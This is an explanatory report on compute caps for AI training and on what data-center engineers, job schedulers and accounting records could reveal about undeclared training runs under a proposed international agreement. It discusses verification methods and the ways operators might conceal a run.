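# What data-center infrastructure engineers can see of undeclared AI training runs

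## Compute caps, training runs and what counts as undeclared

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computation one AI training run may use. Researchers who work on AI governance have proposed such caps as part of an international agreement. They reason that training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips working together for months, and that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can police ideas. A country is unlikely to accept a limit that its rivals could secretly ignore, so the proposals also call for the operator of each large cluster to declare what its chips are doing, and include ways to check those declarations.

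An operator could cheat on such an agreement by running a forbidden training job in a known data center and either leaving it out of the declaration or describing it as something else. Infrastructure staff at the site replace failed servers, administer the job queue and maintain the network, power supply and cooling. They do not design models, and many may never see training code, but they would be looking after the machines used for the forbidden job. Whether they could tell depends first on what training is and how many chips a forbidden amount of it would tie up.

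### Training, inference and reinforcement learning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets their values. In the forward pass, the software runs a batch of text through the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). It then measures how wrong the predictions were and, in the backward pass, works back through the model to compute the gradients, which give the direction of change in each weight that would have reduced the error. Finally, the software changes every weight slightly, a step called the weight update, and starts on the next batch. A large run may repeat this cycle hundreds of thousands of times.

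One chip would take too long to process the training data, so the operator splits the work across many. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips processes its own share of the batch, and the groups then pool their gradients over the interconnect, the fast network that joins AI chips, before any weights change. All the chips therefore move in step, and each step lasts until the slowest one finishes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a high-power computing phase followed by a low-power communicating phase, a cycle that repeats about once a second and sets the iteration cadence. The paper is a preprint and its power data are simulated, but the alternation follows from how synchronous training works.

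Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. The weights stay fixed, and the chips compute only the forward pass. They process a user's prompt in one short burst and then generate the answer token by token, while the serving software adds and removes requests at every step. Kimpson and colleagues treat the resulting load as broadband noise with no regular rhythm. Copies of a model can also answer different users without waiting for one another.

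Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software then changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Generating the attempts can take up most of the computing time and is mechanically the same as inference, but under a treaty it would probably still count as training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, and explicitly includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. On a plain reading, attempts generated to update the weights belong to the run, and an operator who recorded them as inference would be misdescribing part of it.

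### What a cap would limit

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on its provider. Neither rule prohibited larger training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites both as signs of how central training compute has become to AI policy, but describes it as only sometimes a proxy for risk.

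The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bans training runs outright above a far lower threshold, 10^24 FLOP. For models that existed before the agreement began, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP, because many of them are openly available and cannot be recalled, but states can still prevent large modifications. For runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ban, an operator would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute beforehand, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The paper calls these thresholds best guesses. They would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which the paper estimates took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

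No binding international cap on training compute was publicly known in December 2026. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) describes Washington as wanting a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, but according to *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire), nothing in it legally compels the signers to change their behavior.

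Under a cap, a training run would be undeclared if it were missing from the operator's declaration or larger than declared. A series of jobs that each start from the weights saved by the previous job has to count as a single run. Otherwise an operator could stay under any limit by stopping and restarting the training.

### The size of a run in chips and days

Two formulas give the size. The first works from the model:

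FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the passes described above. For each token, the forward pass costs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again. In models that use only some of their parameters for any given token, only the active ones count. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues list it at 3 × 10^24. (Inference needs only the forward pass, so the multiplier there is about 2.)

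The second works from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic. The formula based on chips and time is more useful to infrastructure staff than the one based on parameters and tokens, which model designers handle, because the people running a cluster may know how many chips were busy and for how many days.

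Nvidia's H100, the standard unit for chip counts in much of this literature, has a peak of 989 trillion operations (FLOP) a second in the 16-bit number format. At 40% utilization it sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 290 chips for the same time. The B200, a later Nvidia chip in use in 2026, has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP a second. At 40% utilization it sustains 9 × 10^14, so the same runs need a little less than half as many chips.

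| Run size (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | H100s for 100 days | B200s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval needed above this, Scher and colleagues | 3 | 1 to 2 |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of older models, Scher and colleagues | 29 | 13 |
| 10^24 | General ban, Scher and colleagues | 290 | 130 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, extra duties | 2,900 | 1,300 |
| 10^26 | US order of 2023, reporting (rescinded) | 29,000 | 13,000 |

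These counts are accurate to within a factor of two or three. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, while the rate used in the table gives 18 days, because they assume 50% utilization and an 8-bit format, in which the chip runs twice as fast. Their draft counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format used, whichever total is higher, so that developers can't lower the count by their choice of format. But someone estimating a run's size from the chips would also need to know the format to get it right.

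The hardware formula also does not distinguish training from other work, such as answering customers' questions. It gives an upper limit on how much training a group of chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart base a verification method on this limit, which they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, verifiers check the register, and the operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

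The lower the cap, the harder it is for people inside a data center to notice a run that just exceeds it. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days would occupy 29% of the chips, and it is hard to imagine the site's engineers not knowing that something very large was going on. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period would occupy 0.3%. If all 100,000 chips could work on it at the same efficiency, which they probably could not, it would take seven hours. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, so the clusters that need watching get smaller at the same pace.

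### Known clusters and hidden ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, splits the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. A verifier has to establish that operators have accounted for the use of every cluster they declared, and that nobody is keeping a large cluster secret. Success at one is worth little without the other, because a violator would pick whichever route was less likely to get them caught.

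Finding a hidden cluster is mostly a job for outsiders, and it is hard at the lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would see that load, but the site would blend in with an estimated 335 to 1,325 other data centers of that size or larger. At 1,000 chips, or 100, the size of the load would not help identify the site. At the same power per chip, the 290 H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would draw about 0.3 megawatts. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about intelligence services. They think these services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

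With undeclared use of a known cluster, the main uncertainty is what the chips did, since the address and perhaps the number of chips are already established. The staff also differ from those at a secret site, who would probably know that it was secret and whom the operator would have chosen with that in mind. At a declared site, the operator hired people for ordinary work, and they need ordinary access to do it.

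Baker and colleagues count an unreported cluster inside a known data center, such as an undeclared hall, as a hidden cluster, even though the site's electricians and cooling engineers would walk past it. They treat a false description as a separate kind of breach. The distinction matters to staff because the records have no entry for an unreported cluster but a plausible one for a training run declared as inference.

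### Staff as a source of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verification. Three depend on devices in or around the chips, and three depend mainly on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with employees, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The argument for relying on people is that large groups have trouble keeping secrets. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues note that such lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers.

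If each person who knows of a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63% (1 − 0.99^100) when 100 people know and under 10% when ten do. The 1% is invented and the independence is doubtful, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, but the chance of a report still rises with the number of people who know. Baker and colleagues address computing on the scale of thousands of chips for several months, which on H100s means roughly 10^25 FLOP and up. A run at the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP could involve far fewer machines, and perhaps far fewer people who could report it.

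A whistleblowing channel also needs no new hardware, so states could set one up quickly. It helps protect the technical measures too, because someone who wants to tamper with a sensor or swap a chip usually needs help from others, any of whom could report it. In interviews, unlike in whistleblowing, an employee may unintentionally reveal a violation by giving an answer that conflicts with a colleague's. Scher and Thiergart think both methods are likely to be effective and note their long precedent.

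Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared. This matters especially for infrastructure staff, because a technician who knows that a hall has run at full capacity for two months can't tell whether that is a breach unless she also knows what the operator said the hall was doing.

The draft agreement protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report prohibited training or falsified declarations. It voids any non-disclosure agreement that would silence them and obliges states to offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. A credible report can lead to a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But in the version by Scher and colleagues, an inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block a visit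 to its own data centers. The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It requires only a majority.

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective all this would be, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A violator could confine the work to a small, vetted group that it keeps under surveillance. Automation may also reduce the number of people involved in AI development, although the authors expect that the staff who build and maintain data centers could be among those who remain.

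Kimpson and colleagues object more fundamentally that whistleblower programs and interviews require the verifier to trust the operator's own personnel, just as on-chip monitoring requires it to trust hardware the operator controls. The operator hires and pays these people and can threaten them, and a state operator can do worse. Kimpson and colleagues would rather put a power meter on the cable, outside the operator's control.

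The objection is decisive against using staff statements as evidence that nothing happened, but much weaker against using them as evidence that something did. If a hundred engineers tell an inspector that nothing happened, the statement is worth only as much as their freedom to say otherwise, which in some countries would be very little. A report that something did happen doesn't require trusting the whole workforce, because one person can give a specific claim, such as a date or a set of racks, that inspectors can check. Inspectors using the meter would still need people. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that it detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off, and somebody would then have to find out what the machines had been running.

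## Who runs an AI data center and what each group can access

Infrastructure staff differ widely in what they can look up, so an inspector who wants to know what a set of machines had been running needs to find someone with the right access. A job-queue administrator can see who started a job and how many chips are assigned to it. An electrician in the same building may know only how much power the hall draws. Access also depends on the employer, because a laboratory often trains its models on machines that another company owns, in a building that may belong to a third.

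### Five groups and their daily work

Job postings from OpenAI and Anthropic describe much of this work in detail. They list duties rather than access rights, so they show only indirectly which systems staff can open. Operators in other countries may divide the work differently.

Site reliability engineers keep the cluster's software running. According to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure*, the team maintains the supercomputers the company uses to train its most advanced models. Its engineers install the lowest layers of software on new machines and build the monitoring tools. They also run Kubernetes, a system that places programs on machines and restarts them when they fail, and they try to cut the time a cluster takes to restart from hours to minutes. This work normally requires administrator rights on the machines, which gives these engineers about as much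 access to a training run as anyone outside the research teams. But they work on clusters built for training, so seeing a training job would not by itself surprise them.

Scheduler and capacity administrators decide who gets which chips and monitor their use. OpenAI's *Full Stack Engineer, Fleet Scheduling* describes developers who build dashboards and Gantt charts (bar charts of jobs over time) to track large AI workloads as they run. The team in Anthropic's *Staff / Senior Software Engineer, Compute Capacity* must ensure that every chip the company uses is "accounted for". It maintains the system of labels on workloads, measures utilization across training, inference and evaluation, and reconciles the results with bills from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By September 2026, Anthropic had expanded the team's responsibilities from AI chips to all its infrastructure. Scher and Thiergart want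 verifiers to do similar compute accounting, but Anthropic does it to manage one of its largest expenses.

Network engineers install and maintain the cables and switches that connect the chips. OpenAI's *Datacenter NetDeploy Lead* coordinates this work with the construction and operations teams, and on-site technicians, such as OpenAI's *Datacenter Networking Technician, AI Compute Deployment*, install the cabling from the network plans. Once the network is live, each switch counts the data passing through its ports, and engineers read those counters to find faults. They can also tell which machines exchange a lot of data, but the counters do not include job names. To find out whose traffic it is, they have to check the scheduler's records or ask someone who can.

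Power and cooling engineers run the electrical supply, backup generators, cooling plant and building controls. OpenAI's *Facilities Operations Manager* lists duties that include monitoring how much of the site's capacity is in use and managing outside contractors, but none that require access to the job queue.

Hardware technicians diagnose and replace broken parts. OpenAI's *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead, Industrial Compute* must be on site in Abilene, Texas, five days a week, and works with Oracle's operations teams and the equipment makers. A technician typically starts with a rack position, a serial number and a set of fault readings. None of these identifies the job that was running, although the urgency of a repair may suggest that the job was important.

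The boundaries between these groups are loose inside a laboratory. OpenAI's job posting *Software Engineer, Compute Infrastructure* describes one organization that covers capacity planning, scheduling, networking, hardware health and workload profiling. An engineer there may have access to several groups' systems, or may work closely with someone who does.

### Who employs them

If a laboratory owns and runs its site, all five groups report to the same management. An engineer who notices something odd can ask a colleague for the job name, but the laboratory controls everyone's access and pay.

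A cloud company that hosts a laboratory brings in a second workforce, as Oracle does at Abilene. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues read privacy policies and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 to learn what such companies know about their customers. For billing, providers already recorded which machines a customer had and for how many hours. They also measured power consumption and the traffic between servers to keep the service working properly. Some collected chip readings, such as how busy the processing cores and memory were. Providers had designed their services so that they typically could not inspect a customer's code, data or training settings.

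A cloud engineer would not normally see the name a laboratory gives a job, but could see that one customer had kept 10,000 chips busy for three months. Heim and colleagues think a customer would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing records, but could disguise its work in the power, network and chip readings, probably with some loss of performance. The laboratory doesn't pay the cloud company's staff, which makes them useful as witnesses. However, their employer may depend on the laboratory for a great deal of revenue, and some firms, such as Google, are both the cloud company and the AI developer.

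A landlord supplies only the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own machines and usually its own staff. The landlord's engineers can read the electricity meters and the temperature of the cooling water. They may have no right to enter the room where the chips are.

The table lists each group's likely access, inferred from these job descriptions and the findings of Heim and colleagues. Actual access will differ between companies.

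| Group | Laboratory owns and runs the site | Cloud company hosts the laboratory | Landlord supplies building, power and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site reliability engineers | Job names, chip readings, network counters, server power | Laboratory's staff: job names, chip readings. Cloud's staff: network counters, power, sometimes chip readings | Tenant's staff: as at an owned site. Landlord: no such staff |
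| Scheduler and capacity administrators | Job names, chip readings | Laboratory's staff: job names, chip readings. Cloud's staff: customer name, machines and hours | Tenant's staff: as at an owned site. Landlord: no such staff |
| Network engineers | Network counters; job names on request | Cloud's staff: network counters, no job names | Tenant's staff: network counters. Landlord: at most the lines into the building |
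| Power and cooling engineers | Power by hall, row or rack; no job names | Cloud's staff, or its landlord's: power | Landlord's staff: power for the tenant's space |
| Hardware technicians | Chip readings from faulty machines; sometimes job names | Staff of both companies: chip readings from faulty machines | Tenant's staff: as at an owned site. Landlord's staff: at most cables and indicator lights |

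No cloud company can calculate the total compute used in a training run that a laboratory has split among several providers. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer could stay under a reporting threshold by splitting a model's training this way. A capacity team like Anthropic's, which combines usage data from every cloud the company rents, would be much better placed to find the total.

### What narrows the view

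The table assumes that nobody has tried to hide information from these people. Several ordinary business practices already limit what they can learn to some extent, and an operator with something to hide could use those practices without arousing much suspicion.

How a cloud company rents out its machines affects what its staff can see. If the customer rents a virtual machine, the provider's software (the hypervisor) runs underneath the customer's, and the provider may be able to take chip readings from there. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole machine and installs its own operating system, so the provider has no software on the host. The provider still owns the switches and power meters, and it usually keeps a connection to a small management controller on the server's circuit board, which reports temperatures and faults. A bare-metal customer may share its chip readings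 so that the provider can replace failing parts early, but it can stop sharing them.

Within a laboratory, managers can restrict information to those who need it. Kubernetes lets them limit an engineer to one project's jobs, and code names can hide the purpose of other projects. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, mentions restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as ordinary ways to secure a data center. Staff who work under such restrictions every day have little reason to see a new one as a sign of a treaty violation.

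Compartments hide the purpose of a job much better than they hide its size. If 3,000 chips are busy on a secret project, the scheduler administrators must know those chips are taken, or they would assign them to someone else. The operator could move the chips into a separate cluster with its own small staff. But then 3,000 chips would disappear from the dashboards of a team whose job is to account for them, and managers would have to give that team some explanation.

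Confidential computing shuts out even people with administrator rights on the host. The customer's programs run inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the host's software. On recent hardware, this protection includes encrypted chip memory. The hardware also signs a record of the software it loaded, which the customer can check remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the aim is to protect data in use from the system's owners and operators.

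How much is encrypted depends on the chip. On the H100, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), encryption covers commands and data travelling between the main processor and the AI chip, but not the chip's own memory or NVLink, the direct connection between chips in a server. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200, encrypts both.

In this mode, a cloud engineer can no longer read the customer's model, data or code from the host. According to an article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, the hardware also switches off all the chip's performance counters, which record its internal activity, because an outsider could use them to infer what the chip is doing. The host keeps only the access it needs to manage the chip.

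Confidential computing leaves much visible from outside. The provider still knows which customer has the machines and for how long, and switches still count the data that passes through them, encrypted or not. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that the mode left energy use unchanged or slightly reduced it, because the chips spent more time waiting. Power engineers would therefore see almost as much as before. The laboratory's own administrators, who work inside the protected environment, would also see what they saw before, unless managers had separately restricted their access. Encryption mainly blocks the host's view, so it matters most where a cloud company's employees are the likely witnesses.

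The slowdown would not deter a determined violator. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% in training, all of it from encrypting the traffic between chips, which would add 10 to 15 days to a 100-day run. In well-configured inference, the slowdown was about 1% to 3%. Their paper is a preprint from a company in the confidential-computing business, and they tested a single server with eight B200s. They did not measure traffic between servers, which a large run would depend on, so the slowdown at scale could be greater.

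*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, reports that Nvidia's closed design makes it difficult for outsiders to evaluate how well the protection works. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that confidential mode protects the workload without guaranteeing a trustworthy account of the resources it used. Heim and colleagues hope that the same technology could eventually let a customer prove some facts about its work without revealing the rest. A verifier could then learn some of what encryption hides from the cloud engineer, but this would take further development.

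Automation also reduces the number of people who look at the machines. In the job posting *Software Engineer, Fleet Infrastructure*, OpenAI asks for "push-button automation" of cluster setup and upgrades. In a 2026 posting, *Software Engineer, GPU Infrastructure*, it describes using AI-powered tools to make the machines behind ChatGPT "increasingly autonomous". Neither posting gives the number of engineers per cluster or per thousand chips, so they show the direction of change but not how few people could run a large site in 2026.

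The effect of automation on detection depends on whose work is automated first. Software can restart a failed job or upgrade a machine, but someone still has to replace a broken chip or repair a pump, which is presumably why OpenAI wants its technician lead in Abilene every working day. Automation is therefore likely to reduce the number of reliability engineers and administrators, who can see job names, before it reduces the number of technicians and electricians, who mostly can't. A violator would then have fewer people to win over, but the remaining engineers may see more than their predecessors did, since the people who build a tool for managing every cluster need data from every cluster.

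### Knowing what the operator declared

Even an engineer with full access to the machines still needs to know what the operator declared. A reliability engineer who has spent two months restarting the same job knows that it is a training run and roughly how many chips it uses. But under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the run could still be legal if it was small enough or the authorities had approved it.

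The draft has a general ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so an engineer could recognize a prohibited run above that limit without seeing a declaration. At 40% utilization, 2,000 H100s would pass the limit in about two weeks. The engineer would still have to know the rule and calculate the run's total compute across all its jobs. Staff can apply an outright ban more easily than a permit system, because under a permit system a run's legality depends on a document they may never have seen.

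Most infrastructure engineers probably wouldn't see a company's declarations of its training runs. No treaty requiring such declarations exists, so there is no record of who reads them, but lawyers, senior managers and a compliance team seem most likely to. Engineers don't need to read them to repair a switch or administer a job queue. An engineer who did wonder about a run would find it natural to assume that someone else had declared it, and in a company that runs hundreds of jobs, that assumption would nearly always be right.

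Heim and colleagues propose a partial remedy for cloud companies. A customer with enough chips to train a frontier model would tell the provider how it intended to use them. At least some of the provider's staff would then compare this statement with the provider's own readings and follow up doubtful cases. The proposal assumes that the government wants to catch a customer who breaks the rules. Under an international agreement, the government itself could be breaking the rules, and the provider might have orders not to look.

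Posting the declaration to staff would reach more people. A useful version could be short, listing each block of machines with its location, number of chips, type of work, dates and internal job numbers, plus the total FLOP so far for any training run. Scheduler administrators could compare it with their records almost line by line. Technicians and network engineers could check it against the machines they service, and power engineers would notice if a hall declared idle was drawing full load. Staff could no longer assume that the paperwork was in order, because everyone who worked on those machines could see a false entry.

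The operator might show its staff one list and file another. A verifier could guard against this by sending the list to employees directly, or by asking a few of them in interviews what was on their copy. Honest mismatches would be more common, since any list would soon be slightly wrong as jobs move between machines and chips break. If every small difference led to a report, inspectors would get more reports than they could handle. The declaration would therefore need regular updates and a stated margin of error, which would also make small violations easier to hide.

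Operators would object that the list reveals secrets. The size and timing of a company's training runs would interest its competitors, and knowing which hall holds the most valuable weights would help a thief. Contractors and cloud staff may work for several rival customers in the same month. Because of this kind of concern, Baker and colleagues consider only verification methods that could be made confidential, and they warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information. They would prefer operators to make the declarations themselves, using technology that protects the contents.

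The objection is weaker for this short list than for a full declaration. Baker and colleagues worry most about the theft of models, data and code, and the list would contain none of them. Maintenance staff already know much of what it would contain. For example, a technician who regularly replaces chips in Hall 3 would learn little from reading that it holds 4,000 of them. The list would be sensitive because it gives an overall picture that most employees don't have.

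An operator could therefore show each employee only the entries for the machines they look after. This would keep the full list confidential while still letting employees spot a false description of a single hall. They would not spot a run divided among four halls with a plausible entry for each, because nobody would see enough entries to add them up. Catching that requires someone who can see the whole list, and the capacity team is the obvious choice because it already has the matching records. However, an operator planning a breach would take care to fill that team with loyal people.

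## What job schedulers record

A capacity team gets most of its figures from the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs and records who used them and for how long. If all the work on a cluster goes through one scheduler, its database is the most complete record available of how the chips were used. The database is usually reliable on a job's size and duration, but it contains much less about what the job computed.

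### One training job from request to end

Many AI clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler that comes from scientific supercomputing. Suppose a team at a site with 20,000 H100s wants 1,024 of them for 29 days, enough for about 10^24 FLOP. An engineer submits a short script that specifies the number of servers (128, with eight chips each), a time limit, an account to charge and the command that starts the training.

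Slurm checks whether the team is allowed that many chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked on two Meta clusters with a total of about 24,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Each group of users had a maximum quota that depended on its project. Slurm ranked waiting jobs by factors including the project's allocation and how long the job had waited. On a cluster run this way, a project needs a large quota before it can start a 1,024-chip job, so whoever grants quotas would at least know that the project exists.

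The job then waits until all 1,024 chips are available together, because synchronous training uses every chip in every step and normally can't start with fewer. Engineers call allocating the chips all at once gang scheduling. Slurm also tries to pick servers that are close to one another on the network. It can stop other people's jobs to make room for a high-priority one, though at Meta it could do so only after those jobs had run for two hours. Kokolis and colleagues saw one 1,024-chip job fail and restart 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times. The owners of those jobs would have had good reason to ask what was interrupting them.

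Hardware faults regularly interrupt training. Meta's clusters ran health checks on each server every five minutes. After a serious fault, the scheduler removed the bad server and put the job back in the queue under the same job number, and training resumed from its last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.5 failures per thousand server-days on the larger cluster. At that rate, a job on 128 servers would stop about 24 times in 29 days. They also report an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs of this size, which would mean nearly 90 stops over the same period. These estimates don't agree well, but both imply dozens of restarts.

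Slurm may keep a separate record for each of these restarts, but its standard query shows only the most recent one. An inspector who didn't request the earlier records could mistake a month of training for a job that ran for a few hours.

The job ends when the program finishes, fails or reaches its time limit, or when somebody cancels it. Cancellation can be a normal way to end training. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a cluster of 800 H100s in Japan that a single project used to adapt existing language models for medicine. Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5% of the chip time, because engineers set a generous maximum number of steps and stopped the training once the model was no longer improving.

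Kubernetes, the other widely used system, has no accounting database like Slurm's, so the job history depends on what the operator adds. These additions can produce records similar to Slurm's. *Kalos*, a cluster at Shanghai AI Laboratory, used a scheduler built on Kubernetes. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), the laboratory's scheduler database held each job's submission, start and end times, final status, requested chips and working directory.

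### What the user writes and what the system measures

SchedMD's manual page for *sacct*, the command that prints Slurm's job records, lists more than 100 fields. The ones in the table matter most for finding an undeclared run.

| Field | Contents | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Job name, comment, workload key | Free text | The user can write anything |
| Account | The project that pays for the chips | The user chooses among accounts that an administrator has granted |
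| Software image | The location of the packaged software the job asked for | The user supplies it |
| Submission command | The full command that submitted the job | Slurm copies what the user typed |
| User | The login that ran the job | Slurm records it |
| Chips and servers | How many chips the job received, and on which servers | Slurm records them when it allocates the chips |
| Start, end and elapsed time | When the job ran | Slurm measures them |
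| Restarts | How often the job went back into the queue | Slurm counts them |
| Final state | Completed, cancelled, failed, timed out and so on | Slurm records it |
| Exit code | A number that the job returns as it ends | The user's script typically sets it |

The software image could help distinguish training a large model from serving one, because the two use different software. But the field contains only the image's file location, and someone may have replaced the file since. A stored copy of the job script would be better evidence, since it often contains the command that starts the training. Slurm keeps these scripts only if the site's administrators enable this.

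An ordinary user can't change the number of chips or the start time in the database, but the operator's administrators might be able to, because they control both the scheduler and the database. The measured fields are therefore strong evidence against a team hiding a run from its own employer, but weaker evidence against an employer hiding one from inspectors. A falsified entry would still have to match repair tickets, power readings and, on rented machines, another company's bills.

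By default, Slurm shows ordinary users only the records of their own jobs. They can request everyone's unless the site has restricted this, while administrators can see all of them. At a site with the restriction, a network engineer who wanted to know which job was using a set of servers would have to ask an administrator.

The database often does not show whether a job was training or inference. *OmniPilot* (2026), which describes a tool that advises users on how to run language models, tried to learn from the Slurm history of a shared cluster. It could identify only 903 of 500,000 jobs as resembling vLLM, a common program for serving models. The database recorded how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model it used or how much text it processed. The study did not read the job scripts, for privacy reasons, so an inspector with access to them could probably have classified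 many more jobs.

Even with inside knowledge, the researchers who studied Shanghai AI Laboratory's jobs relied partly on job names to sort them into pretraining (the main training of a new model), evaluation and other types. This worked because nobody had a reason to choose misleading names, which would not be a safe assumption under a treaty. Comparing job names with other evidence might expose false ones.

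### How few jobs use most of the chips

Several operators have published traces, which are logs of every job on a cluster over some months. In the recent ones, a small share of the jobs used most of the chip time, so an inspector looking for a large run can ignore most of the records.

Large jobs took a smaller share of chip time before large language models. Microsoft's Philly trace, from 2017, covers 113,000 jobs on 2,490 chips, and the average job requested fewer than two chips. According to *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019), the users were product groups training models for tasks such as image classification and speech recognition. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) warned that the trace might no longer represent modern clusters. On an Alibaba cluster in 2020, single-chip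 jobs took more than 68% of the chip time. Three years later, they took less than 2% on the two clusters in Acme, the Shanghai laboratory's data center.

| Cluster | Data from | Chips | Jobs counted as large | Share of jobs | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme, Kalos | 2023 | 2,416 | Pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Acme, Seren | 2023 | 2,288 | Pretraining | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| Meta, RSC-1 | 2023–24 | 16,000 | 256 chips or more | Under 10% | Over 66% |
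| Meta, RSC-2 | 2023–24 | 8,000 | 256 chips or more | Under 10% | Over 52% |
| SAKURAONE | 2024–25 | 800 | 136 chips or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |

Shared clusters have the same imbalance on a smaller scale. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) studied 7,399 jobs and found that 95% were requests for one chip, but the few larger jobs took a disproportionate share of the time. This study, *OmniPilot* and the SAKURAONE paper are preprints, and none of the traces comes from a cluster as large as the biggest AI sites of 2026. The imbalance should be at least as strong at a site built mainly for training, since a frontier run needs thousands of chips at once.

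Meta's larger cluster received about 7,200 jobs a day. Whatever the job was called, a run on 1,024 chips would appear near the top of a list sorted by chip time. Sorting works less well for runs near the lowest thresholds in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100s can reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, and a 16-chip job is small for any of these clusters. It would stand out more for its length, because most jobs on SAKURAONE finished within tens of minutes.

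A treaty breach could look like ordinary business to an engineer, with a customer using the machines for the work they were bought for. SAKURAONE's designers, for example, sized the cluster for further training of an existing 70-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models.

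### Reconciling the records with the chips

Sorting the records helps only if the job is in them. To find missing work, an inspector can use compute accounting, which starts from the hardware:

remainder = installed chip-days − downtime − declared use

Engineers can calculate installed chip-days from the chip inventory and the dates the chips went into service. Subtracting the downtime shown in repair records and the use the operator declared leaves the chip-days that nobody has yet explained.

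The table works this out for 20,000 H100s over 30 days. The figures for downtime and declared use are invented.

| | Chip-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Installed (20,000 × 30) | 600,000 | 100% |
| Downtime | 18,000 | 3% |
| Declared use | 552,000 | 92% |
| Remainder | 30,000 | 5% |

The remaining 30,000 chip-days are enough for about 10^24 FLOP, the draft agreement's general limit, if chips run at 40% of their 16-bit peak. The 1,024-chip job described above would fit almost exactly within them. With 8-bit arithmetic, the same chip-days could supply about twice as much computation. Konishi and colleagues measured 711 to 815 trillion operations a second per chip in unofficial benchmark runs on 256 to 768 H100s, about double the rate assumed here.

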